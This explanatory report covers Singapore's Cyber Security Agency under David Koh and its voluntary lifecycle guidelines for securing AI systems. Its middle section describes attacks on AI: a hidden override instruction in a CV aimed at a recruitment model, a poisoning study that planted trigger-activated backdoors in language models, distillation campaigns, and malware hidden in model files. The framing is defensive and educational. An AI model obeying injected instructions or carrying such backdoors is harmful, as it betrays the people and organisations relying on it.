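# David Koh and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on securing AI across its lifecycle

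## Who is David Koh, and what has he said about securing AI?

David Koh is a Singaporean official who led the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), the country's national cybersecurity authority, from its founding in April 2015 until he retired on 1 July 2026. Under him the agency argued that AI is software with some extra weaknesses of its own, and that whoever runs an AI system should secure it at every stage, from planning to disposal. Most of the detail is in documents that CSA issued as an institution. Koh's own speeches and letters deal mainly with a neighbouring subject, which is what attackers can do with AI. (The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, uses the same initials as CSA and is a different body.)

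Koh retired at 61 after 42 years in public service. He came to cybersecurity from the military. His biography on Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker* page lists his earlier posts as chief signals officer, director of military security, defence cyber chief and deputy secretary for technology at the Ministry of Defence. In 2018, the year of Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, he became Commissioner of Cybersecurity as well as chief executive of CSA. He led the response to two large intrusions. In 2018, hackers stole the personal data of 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a healthcare group. In the second intrusion, which Singapore disclosed in 2025, an espionage group known as UNC3886 targeted the country's four major telecommunications operators.

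*Retirement and Appointment of Chief Executive of Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026), published by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, which manages CSA, credits Koh with developing Singapore's approach to AI security. In the Straits Times report *Singapore cybersecurity chief David Koh retires*, Lee (2026) links that work to Koh's second job as the ministry's chief of digital security and technology, which he held from January 2022 to May 2026. Neither account describes what he personally decided or wrote.

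Gwenda Fong, who worked at CSA from 2017 to 2022 and helped draft the Cybersecurity Act, succeeded him in both CSA posts. Koh is now a senior adviser to the ministry and to CSA, and deputy chairman of Ensign InfoSecurity, a cybersecurity company, so anything he has said since July comes from someone who also has a position in the industry.

CSA is part of the Prime Minister's Office. Koh (2025), in *Speech by Mr David Koh, Chief Executive of CSA*, said at the agency's tenth anniversary dinner that the government had formed it from existing units, the main one being a team of 30 officers at the Ministry of Home Affairs. The agency oversees national cybersecurity, coordinates the response to serious incidents and works with the lead authority in each critical sector. It therefore regulates some organisations and only advises the rest, and its work on AI is largely advisory.

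### The terms CSA uses

The agency most closely regulates the owners of critical information infrastructure (CII), the computer systems that essential services depend on. The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026) lists the sectors: government, the security and emergency services, healthcare, transport, water, energy, banking and finance, the media, and infocomm (information and communications). Lee summarises the Cybersecurity Act as requiring CII operators to meet cybersecurity standards and report serious incidents. A 2024 amendment extended the law to key digital services and to outside suppliers whose compromise could disrupt an essential service.

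A model is the trained component that turns an input into a prediction, a piece of text or a decision. An AI system is the model together with the data, software, infrastructure and connections that let it do a job. In a bank's fraud detector, for instance, the model scores each payment, while the system also includes the transaction feed, the servers and the link used to block a card when the score is high. The glossary in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) gives a more abstract definition, based on a machine inferring from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and does not list the parts. But CSA also asks readers to consider security "holistically at the system level", and its argument depends on the wider sense of an AI system.

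CSA writes for system owners, the organisations that adopt an AI system and are responsible for it, whether or not they built the model. A hospital that rents a model from a foreign developer is a system owner. This means that the component a responsible organisation understands least will often come from an outside supplier.

"Secure by design" means that builders put security in from the start, when the plan is still easy to change. "Secure by default" means that the protections are already on when the product arrives. For example, an AI assistant is secure by default if it cannot read any company files until an administrator grants access. CSA applies both principles to AI "as with all software systems", and does not treat AI as an exception that needs a separate theory of security.

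### What the agency published

CSA has set out its position on securing AI in three documents. It launched the Guidelines, a short statement of principles, and the Companion Guide, a longer catalogue of practical controls, on 15 October 2024 during Singapore International Cyber Week, the annual conference Koh started in 2016. CSA compiled the Companion Guide with AI and cybersecurity practitioners, and system owners can pick the controls that suit their case. The third document, the Addendum on "Securing Agentic AI", extends the other two to AI agents, systems in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools. CSA put the Addendum out for comment from 22 October to 31 December 2025, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' note *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems*, and finalised it in June 2026.

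The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) writes that the Guidelines "are not mandatory", but it strongly encourages organisations to consider them. It describes the Companion Guide as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. On the web page for both documents, *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024), CSA promises to maintain them as "living resources".

The ideas came from outside Singapore. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) lists its sources, including joint guidance from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and two public catalogues of attacks on machine learning. A consultation over the summer of 2024 drew 28 submissions from technology companies, security firms and professional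 associations. The launch statement does not quote Koh, which is a little unusual for a flagship document at a conference he founded.

### What Koh has said himself

Koh comes closest to stating the problem in his own voice in the foreword to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Cyber Landscape 2023* (2024), an annual review of threats. The foreword dates from July 2024, the month the consultation opened. It is almost certainly his, since it is in the first person and its writer recalls describing the same worries in past issues. After several sentences on criminals using generative AI for phishing and deepfakes, he writes, "Even less well understood is how AI itself is vulnerable to attacks", and adds that this can expose organisations eager for AI's benefits to new risks. This is a brief remark in a long text about ransomware, scams and a worldwide IT outage, but it contains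 the premise of the Guidelines.

Three months later, in the week of the launch, Koh compared cybersecurity to the brakes of a car, telling reporters that a country that wants to "drive fast" needs "good brakes" (Solano, 2024, *‘Cybersecurity is an enabler to the benefits of emerging technologies’*). His point was that security lets people use a technology more boldly, because they can stop. CSA reasons similarly in the Guidelines, writing that users must have confidence in AI before they can reap its benefits. But Koh was speaking about cybersecurity as a whole, and about the 650 million people of Southeast Asia coming online among scammers, not about AI models, so quoting the comparison as his view of AI security extends it beyond what he said.

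In *Singapore's Cyber Strategy*, a Techsauce interview during the 2025 conference, Koh said that legislation moves too slowly for fields such as AI and quantum computing, so CSA issues early guidance and asks for comment. "We admit that we don't have all the answers," he said. This helps to explain why the AI documents are voluntary and why the agency keeps revising them. In the same interview, he warned of a "first-mover disadvantage" in quantum-safe encryption, because organisations that commit too early will probably choose wrongly and have to start again. He advised them to take stock of their existing encryption and buy equipment that can be upgraded. In both fields, he wanted organisations to start preparing before the answers were settled.

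By contrast, his keynote at the GITEX Asia technology conference on 9 April 2026 has very little to do with AI. In *Cyber Stability*, Koh (2026) argued that states need a predictable cyberspace as the post-war international order frays. He urged governments to keep talking to rivals, deepen cooperation between their cyber agencies and uphold the existing norms of state behaviour. He mentioned AI as one of the benefits that an unstable cyberspace would put at risk, but did not discuss how an organisation should secure an AI system.

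### The letter of 5 May 2026

Less than a month after that speech, Koh wrote an open letter to the boards and chief executives of every CII owner in Singapore. It is his most substantial signed statement on AI. He wrote that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at the time, had "materially shifted the cyber security baseline" within the past month, and that directors should not leave the matter to their IT departments.

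Computer Weekly's *CSA* reports that Koh noted that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a product's makers don't yet know about and so haven't patched. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, had reported that Mythos was the first model it had tested to complete a 32-step simulation of breaking into a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to vetted defenders, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was widely available. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's cyber capability as "High", one step below "Critical". A "High" model can run operations against reasonably hardened targets or speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities, while a "Critical" model could develop zero-day exploits and compromise critical systems without human help.

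Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state for digital development and information, told Parliament the same day that the government had no access to Mythos and was following it through partners who did. The letter therefore relied on other people's measurements. That was probably enough for its purpose, because Koh was asking boards to check whether plans they had made for slower attackers still worked, which did not require a precise estimate of what one model could do.

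His central claim was that the assumptions behind existing controls and incident response plans "may no longer be valid". His reasons were that finding vulnerabilities was getting faster and cheaper, attackers could tailor their deceptions to each victim, and the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation was shrinking. In its review of 2023, CSA cited an estimate that the average organisation takes more than 200 days to patch a vulnerability. That delay was already risky when attackers needed weeks to find a weakness, and in May Tan estimated that AI could now find some within hours or minutes.

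Koh asked boards to commission a formal review of their exposure, and his questions were practical ones:

- Do current risk assessments take account of AI-enabled threats, both to office IT and to operational technology, the computers that control physical plant?
- Are patching, vulnerability management and incident response fast enough for the new pace of attack?
- Can the organisation see what it depends on among outside suppliers?
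- Does it properly govern its own use of AI, above all where AI tools touch sensitive data, software development or critical systems?

The findings were to go to the board or an executive risk committee. If a review found a material gap, Koh wanted either a plan to close it or an explicit decision to accept the risk, and a change in spending priorities if necessary. The Online Citizen's headline called this an order. *MDDI's Response to PQ on AI-enabled Cybersecurity Risks*, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's written account of the government's reply to Parliament, uses the phrase "clear expectations". CSA planned to follow up through the authorities that lead each sector.

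The ministers' tone was calmer than Koh's. Tan called the threat a "continuum rather than a step change", since openly available models were improving too and would probably match Mythos within months. The ministry likewise said AI amplified an existing risk rather than creating a wholly new category. These views differ less from Koh's than they seem to, because someone can believe AI adds no new kind of attack and still conclude that defences designed for slower attackers need changing. Both descriptions also fit CSA's habit of treating AI as an extension of ordinary cybersecurity.

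### A different subject from the Guidelines

Only the question about the organisation's own use of AI relates to the Guidelines, which address cybersecurity risks *to* AI systems. The other questions concern attackers who use AI, so they would apply even to a power company that had never bought an AI product. The Guidelines expressly exclude the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, disinformation and deepfake scams. They also leave out AI safety, fairness, transparency and inclusion, so an organisation could follow the Guidelines fully and still run a biased model, or one that gives dangerous advice when nobody has tampered with it.

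CSA also excludes "cybersecurity risks introduced by AI systems", but this exclusion is hard to apply. On the next page, CSA warns that an AI system creates a new attack surface, meaning new points of entry, for the wider network it connects to. A system owner would reasonably call that a risk introduced by AI. CSA concedes that some of its recommendations overlap with the subjects it leaves out. For example, its advice on monitoring is meant to catch models that have drifted or broken down as well as models under attack.

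Koh's last statement in office came closer to the lifecycle approach. On 30 June 2026, the day before he retired, he was quoted at the end of the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026). He said defenders must "lock down, find first, and fix fast", which means hardening systems before an intruder gets a foothold, discovering vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them, and closing the gaps quickly. He added, "This cycle should be continuous, rather than point-in-time checks." The Guidelines similarly advise reassessing the risks of AI more often than those of conventional software. But Koh's cycle is a routine for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in any computer system, while the lifecycle in the Guidelines follows a single AI system through five stages. The last stage, disposal, has no counterpart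 in his formula. In the same press release, the agency, not Koh, describes AI systems as increasingly attractive targets.

In his first exclusive interview after retiring, Koh returned to the subject of attackers. CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, published it on 27 July under the headline *AI cyberattacks mean we can't defend ourselves the same way as before* (2026). The lifecycle framework is Koh's chiefly in the sense that he led CSA while it wrote the documents. His ministry credits him with the approach, but CSA made the case for securing AI from planning to disposal in its own name.

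## Why does CSA say that protecting the model is not enough?

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) bases its case on a statement in the Guidelines that hardening only the AI model is "insufficient to ensure a holistic defence against AI ...". Hardening a model means making the trained component itself more resistant to attack, for instance by training it on examples of attackers' tricks. CSA gives its reasons in several places and never sets them out together, but combined they make a fairly simple argument.

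CSA starts from the claim that AI is "a type of software system" and so inherits the ordinary risks of software. An intruder can log in to the model's server with a stolen password, or flood a cloud service with traffic until it stops responding, however robust the model is. Ethos' *AI* (2025), an article in the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College, compares AI to "any other software" and adds submarine cables to the list of weak points, since people who use an AI tool depend on the cables that carry its traffic. Ethos credits the article to Justiin Ang and Yik Jiawei, not Koh, and presents it as an explanation from CSA and a division of the ministry that manages CSA.

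A model learns its behaviour from data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. This allows a family of attacks, known as adversarial machine learning, that exploit how a model learns or responds. For instance, an attacker can corrupt the examples a model learns from, or study its answers to uncover hidden information.

An AI system connects to other systems, so a weakness in it can expose them. In *Opening Address by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the AiSP AI Security Summit*, a speech he gave as a senior minister of state, Puthucheary (2024) described how AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of files while trying to share a dataset. The files included passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 Microsoft Teams messages. No attacker was involved, and a better model would not have prevented the exposure.

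An organisation that secures only its model addresses some machine-learning attacks but leaves its servers, suppliers and connections no more secure than before. The Guidelines reprint a matrix from MITRE ATLAS, one of the public catalogues CSA drew on. The matrix lists phishing and the use of valid accounts alongside data poisoning, and an attacker can use whichever is easiest.

### Inputs that mislead a trained model

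In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input without altering the model itself. Puthucheary cited MIT researchers who 3D-printed a turtle that an AI system classified as a rifle, even from different angles. Image classifiers rely on statistical patterns in the pixels, which aren't always the features a person would use. An attacker can therefore search for a surface pattern that makes the classifier misidentify the object while people still see a turtle. Researchers at the security company McAfee misled Mobileye, a driver-assistance system that Tesla once used, by making small changes to speed-limit signs.

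Prompt injection does the same to language models by hiding an instruction in text the model will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C imagines a recruitment tool that uses a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate adds a hidden instruction to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may follow it.

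The model receives the request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what should come next. There is no firm boundary between the two, even though the tool's developer thinks of the request as an instruction and the CV as data. Developers can make the attack harder by training the model to give priority to the real instructions or by marking the untrusted text. David C, a British specialist, doubts that anything will stop the attack completely, and advises developers to concentrate on limiting what the rest of the system can do when the model gets it wrong. Independently of the Guidelines, he reached the same conclusion as CSA, at least for this attack, that the more dependable protection is outside the model.

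### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants examples in the data that a model will learn from. The aim is often to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of a language model's training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they learn from so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters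 (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each one began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random word fragments, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded output, and successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

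Most system owners never train a language model from scratch, but many fine-tune one, which means training a finished model further on their own examples. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, by fine-tuning it on data that included poisoned examples. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

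The study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to corrupt a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a subtler one, such as slipping flaws into computer code, might need more documents. The researchers also didn't check whether a backdoor from early training survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In one of their smaller experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. But the study does show that a big dataset can't be relied on to dilute the poisoned documents.

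### Copying a model and recovering its data

An extraction attack copies a model without access to its files. The attacker sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains another model to imitate them. Developers call this technique distillation and use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of those to MiniMax, which it said had switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

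Anthropic is both the alleged victim and a competitor, so this is one side's account. The American government later made the same accusation against these three companies and three others, in a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026. (CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is roughly CSA's American counterpart.)

Attackers can extract information from a model without breaking into the developer's systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from July 2026, tried to obtain the private reasoning that its models produce before they answer. They did this by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking the company's encryption or compromising a database. A single prompt of this kind can look harmless, and Anthropic found that the pattern became clear only when tens of thousands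 of similar prompts arrived from coordinated accounts. Its defences therefore include checks on who opens an account and monitoring across all accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that newer defences cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%.

A hospital that rents a model loses little if someone copies it, but a bank that has built its own fraud detector is at greater risk, because a criminal with a good copy could test fraudulent payments on it in private until one got through.

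Inference attacks target the training data. In membership inference, which CSA defines in its glossary, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set. Models often respond more confidently to examples from their training data, and an attacker can look for that difference. If everyone in the training set had cancer, an attacker who learns that a neighbour's record was in it also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Puthucheary gave a more direct example of leakage, saying that attackers can manipulate ChatGPT into reproducing its training data, which may include names, addresses and phone numbers.

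In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a 2023 post for CISA, Lai and Spring suggest on these grounds that organisations restrict access to a model as tightly as access to the data it was trained on. If they are right, an old model file needs the same care as an old patient database. This is why CSA's lifecycle includes disposal.

### Compromise through suppliers

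A supply-chain attack reaches an organisation through something it obtained from others. In the case of the poisoned web pages above, that was a dataset. In 2026, attacks also came through software libraries and model files.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets an application switch between language models, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store for Python software. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* attributes the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group. The attackers could publish under LiteLLM's name because an earlier compromise of the security scanner Trivy had exposed an access token. Their code stole cloud credentials and other keys. NSCC's *Security Alert*, a warning to users of Singapore's national supercomputing centre, said that the code ran every time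 Python started, even in programs that never called LiteLLM.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before administrators quarantined them. The first complaint came after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetch the newest version, which explains how a release that was minutes old spread so far. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, since one company's automated systems can fetch the same package many times. The attack did not involve machine learning and would have worked as well against a library for drawing charts.

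In the other case, the attack came through model files. The Guidelines warn that attackers can encode malware in a model's parameters, which researchers had demonstrated in the laboratory by 2021. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that attackers have used a simpler method. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found five malicious models that had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

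In the largest campaign, the attacker added malware for controlling Windows computers remotely to the end of two model files, past the point where model-loading software stops reading. Both models loaded and ran as usual. The attacker then rewrote their chat templates, the small scripts that format each conversation, so the models would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command unpacked the malware from the model file already on the user's disk.

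Five malicious models in 3.27 million is a very low rate, although a scan finds only the kinds of tampering it checks for. The parameters were clean, and Düzgün could remove the malware without altering them, so hardening these models would not have helped.

### When each attack enters and when it does harm

CSA's five stages are planning and design, development, deployment, operations and maintenance, and end of life. The attacks fall across them unevenly:

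| Attack | Where the attacker gets in | Where the harm appears |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion and prompt injection | Operations | Operations, usually at once |
| Data poisoning | Development, or a later update | Operations, when an input contains the trigger |
| Extraction | Operations, through ordinary queries | Outside the system, in someone else's model |
| Inference of training data | Operations, or after a careless disposal | Among the people the data describes |
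| Malicious library or model file | Development, or a later update | On installation, or when a user runs the hidden program |

Poisoning is the strongest reason to think in terms of a lifecycle, because its effects can appear long after the data was poisoned. Suppose a hospital buys a poisoned dataset in January, fine-tunes a model on it in March, and the trigger first appears in an input in November. Staff who look only at the running model will see a strange output but not its cause. To find the cause, they need a record of which data went into the model and where it came from, and someone must have started that record in January, when nothing seemed wrong.

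The argument is weaker for evasion, where entry and harm both happen during operations. But even though no attack in the table begins in planning, that is when an owner decides what the model will connect to, and so how much damage a misleading input can do later. A more serious problem is that many owners can't see the development stage at all. The hospital can keep records about its own dataset, but if it rents a model, it can't search the billions of words the developer used.

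### How far the comparison with software holds

CSA compares AI with "all software systems" or, on its web page for the Guidelines, with "all digital systems". Lai and Spring had made the same argument for CISA the year before, writing in a post that "AI is a type of software system". They go slightly further than CSA by calling AI "a critical type of software". They also address manufacturers, while CSA addresses the organisations that adopt AI.

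Lai and Spring argue that weaknesses specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's outputs can craft a clever input, but can also break into the computer the model runs on, which attackers already know how to do. The LiteLLM attack fits this view well, but the extraction campaigns fit it less well because OpenAI's attackers got what they wanted without breaking into anything. An owner who waited to address AI-specific problems until the ordinary ones were solved would probably wait too long.

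Much of ordinary security practice still applies. Access control limits who can query a model, and so who can copy it or probe its training data. Logs show the patterns that reveal extraction. A company with an inventory of its components would have known within minutes whether it had installed one of the two bad versions of LiteLLM. But inventories work less well for data. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can confirm that a dataset hasn't changed since the owner bought it, but it can't show whether 250 of the documents were poisoned from the start.

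The comparison is least convincing for repairs. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers learned to send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so it can't mistake one for the other, and the attack is now rare. Language models offer no such separation between commands and text. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

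A programmer who finds a fault in conventional software can usually change the lines responsible and test that the rest still works. A model's behaviour is spread across its parameters, and retraining it to remove one fault may alter something else. Testers have no complete specification to check the model against, because no one can write down in advance the right answer for every possible CV. Large conventional programs also have incomplete specifications and undiscovered bugs, so the difference in testing is one of degree, but their developers can at least read the instructions the program follows.

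CSA accepts much of this. The Guidelines describe a "fundamental difference" between traditional software, which follows explicit rules, and AI, which learns without detailed instructions for each task. CSA draws a modest practical conclusion, that risk assessments should be more frequent, perhaps with continuous monitoring. Frequent assessment helps when a model changes or when researchers publish a new attack. It does much less against a backdoor, which could go undetected in every assessment until someone uses the trigger.

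## What does CSA ask for at each of the five stages, and is any of it compulsory?

The Guidelines contain 14 recommendations across five stages, all of them voluntary. But CSA has also added AI to its two cybersecurity certifications, and owners of critical information infrastructure (CII) must obtain the more demanding one by the end of 2027.

In November 2023, CSA co-sealed, or formally endorsed, the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the American agency CISA. It then drafted its own guidelines for organisations that adopt AI. CSA says the responses to the 2024 consultation helped it give clearer advice and bring the text closer to international standards.

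### The risk assessment

CSA writes that there is "no one-size-fits-all solution", because organisations use AI in such different ways. It asks each owner to draw up its own defence plan in four steps:

1. Assess the security risks to the AI system, following best practice or the organisation's existing method for assessing risk.
2. Decide which risks to address first, given their level, their impact and the resources available.
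3. Choose controls, for instance from the Companion Guide, and implement them across the lifecycle.
4. Evaluate the risk that remains, and either reduce it further or accept it.

The fourth step matters most for weaknesses that no control fully removes, such as prompt injection. Someone has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and putting the decision in writing lets a later reviewer see who made it and why.

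CSA expects owners to revisit planning, development and deployment many times while building a system. It also accepts that a team with its own machine-learning pipeline may divide the work differently.

A hypothetical bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions. It buys a language model from an outside developer, fine-tunes it on 50,000 past customer conversations and runs it in the bank's own cloud account. The chatbot can look up a customer's balance but can't move money. The steps and records described for this bank are one reasonable way to follow CSA's recommendations, but CSA doesn't prescribe them.

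### Planning and design

Recommendation 1.1 is to train everyone involved, from developers to senior leaders, in the security risks of AI, so that they can make an informed decision about adopting it. Recommendation 1.2 is to assess the security risks by modelling threats to the whole system, so that the owner knows which risks to prioritise.

At the bank, the project team and the executive in charge attend a session on prompt injection and data leakage. They then list everything the chatbot can read or do, and ask what a hostile customer could achieve with each item. The most obvious danger is that someone talks the chatbot into revealing another person's balance. The team therefore decides that the bank's ordinary login system, never the chatbot, will choose which account to open, and will pass on only the balance of the customer who has logged in.

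The team records the risks in a register and names a person responsible for each. It also writes down why the chatbot can't make payments, so that anyone who later wants to add payments has to address the original reason.

### Development

This stage has four recommendations. The first, 2.1, is that owners should secure the supply chain, which includes training data, models, software libraries and the interfaces that connect programs, since each component may introduce new vulnerabilities. CSA suggests checking the code, consulting vulnerability databases and using a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components). Suppliers should follow recognised standards, or the owner should manage the risk another way.

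Recommendation 2.2 is to consider security when choosing a model, because different types have different weaknesses. CSA mentions the model's complexity, how easily people can explain its behaviour, and how sensitive its training data is. Recommendation 2.3 is to identify, track and protect AI assets, which include prompts, logs and assessments as well as models and data. CSA warns that sensitive data and intellectual property are otherwise at risk. Recommendation 2.4 says owners should secure the development environment, because a breach there could expose personal data or let an attacker poison or steal the model.

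The bank asks the developer where the model's training data came from, gets a partial answer and records the gap as a remaining risk. It also considers a simpler program that picks from 300 approved answers. That would be much harder to manipulate but would handle unusual questions badly, so the bank chooses the language model and notes the trade-off.

Before fine-tuning, the engineers remove names and account numbers from the old conversations to reduce what the model could leak. They record a version number and checksum for the model, the dataset and the chatbot's standing instructions. Only four people can change the training data, and the system logs every change.

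### Deployment

Recommendation 3.1 applies the protections that 2.4 sets for development to the live infrastructure, and adds firewalls. Recommendation 3.2 is to prepare incident response plans, because AI systems can behave unpredictably. CSA's examples of incidents range from a malfunctioning chatbot to disruption of critical infrastructure. Recommendation 3.3 is to release a system only after security checks, since misuse, data breaches and manipulation can damage users' trust and the organisation's reputation.

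CSA is vague about what those checks should be. In the Guidelines it asks for "appropriate and effective security checks and evaluation", and its launch announcement mentions benchmarking and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. The Companion Guide is more detailed. Its controls include adversarial testing, model hardening and input validation, along with ordinary measures such as secure coding, access control and logging, according to BABL AI's *Singapore’s Cyber Security Agency Releases Comprehensive Guides to Enhance AI System Security*.

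The bank hires testers for two weeks. They can't obtain anyone else's balance, but they get the chatbot to promise a refund that the bank doesn't offer. The engineers restrict what it can say about refunds, the testers try again, and the bank keeps both reports. The incident plan states who can switch the chatbot off overnight and how customers will reach a person instead.

### Operations and maintenance

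Recommendation 4.1 is that owners should monitor the system's inputs, because people have already tricked AI systems with crafted inputs. CSA adds that, for privacy reasons, an outside provider might not log inputs, so an owner that needs logs may have to keep its own. Recommendation 4.2 is to monitor outputs and behaviour, since a system can be attacked or degrade on its own. Recommendation 4.3 is to manage the risks of updates, because changing the data or model can alter the system's behaviour. Recommendation 4.4 is to give users a way to report problems, because monitoring won't catch everything.

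Logging creates a privacy risk because customers will type private information into a chatbot, which makes the logs that help investigators worth stealing too. CSA words its advice cautiously, saying that owners "may wish to" log inputs. The bank masks account numbers, restricts access to the logs and deletes them after six months unless an investigation needs them.

The bank also sets an alert for accounts that send hundreds of similar questions, a possible sign of an extraction attack. When the developer releases a new version of the model, the bank repeats the tests it ran before launch and compares the results. One customer reports that the chatbot behaved oddly after she pasted in an email. Staff reproduce the problem, find an instruction hidden in the email, and add the case to the test set.

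### End of life

The last stage has one recommendation, 5.1, which is to dispose of data and models securely and in line with the relevant standards or regulations. CSA reasons that models learn from large amounts of data, some of which may be confidential, so careless disposal can cause a breach. The Guidelines don't set out a disposal procedure.

After three years, the bank replaces its chatbot. Current staff check the asset list from the development stage and find a backup and a contractor's test copy they had never heard of. They delete the copies of the model and the fine-tuning data, get written confirmation from the contractor, and keep only the records the bank still needs. They also close the account the chatbot used to look up customers' balances. The recommendation mentions only data and models, but an abandoned account that can still read balances would also be dangerous.

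### Comparison with British and American guidance

The 2023 UK–US guidelines have four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. CSA's first four stages match these closely, but CSA has a separate fifth stage for end of life. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, also has five phases, the last of which is "secure end of life".

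The UK government notes that international frameworks don't agree on what makes up the AI lifecycle, so the number of stages shouldn't be given too much weight. But a separate stage for retiring a system is useful in practice, because the people who built the system may have left by then, and retirement tasks listed under maintenance are easy to forget.

Singapore and Britain influenced each other. CSA drew on the 2023 guidelines, and the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists both CSA's Guidelines and its Companion Guide as references, although this doesn't show which ideas Britain took from them. The subject has since been covered by a formal European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

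### What binds whom

| Document or scheme | Who must follow it | What it asks about AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and Companion Guide | Nobody | 14 recommendations and a catalogue of optional controls |
| Cyber Essentials mark | Organisations that choose to apply | Basic controls on the use of AI, if the certificate covers AI security |
| Cyber Trust mark | CII owners, their auditors and some licensed security firms; optional for others | An assessment of AI risks, if the certificate covers AI security |
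| CII code of practice | CII owners | General controls on systems connected to CII |

Cyber Essentials is the simpler certification, for organisations with little IT expertise. Most of them use AI tools and don't train their own models, so the AI clauses in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cyber Essentials mark* (2025) deal largely with employees and chatbots. An organisation certified for AI security must:

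- list the AI tools it uses, including free public ones, to uncover "shadow AI" that staff use without approval;
- record which datasets go into those tools and which come out;
- assess whether a leak of the inputs would do harm, and review inputs and outputs for signs of manipulation;
- control what data staff may enter into AI tools, and keep audit logs where the tools support them;
- make sure employees report unexpected AI behaviour, and include AI incidents in its response plan.

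These requirements are narrower than the Guidelines. They don't include testing a model against attackers or securely disposing of it, although the ordinary rules on wiping hardware still apply. But they are concrete enough for an assessor to check.

The Cyber Trust mark is for organisations with greater risks or resources, and has five levels. It is closer to the Guidelines because applicants assess their own risks against a list of scenarios. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust Marks expanded to Include Cloud Security* (2025) gives the example of an attacker manipulating an organisation's language model with malicious prompts. The certificate lasts three years, with an audit every year.

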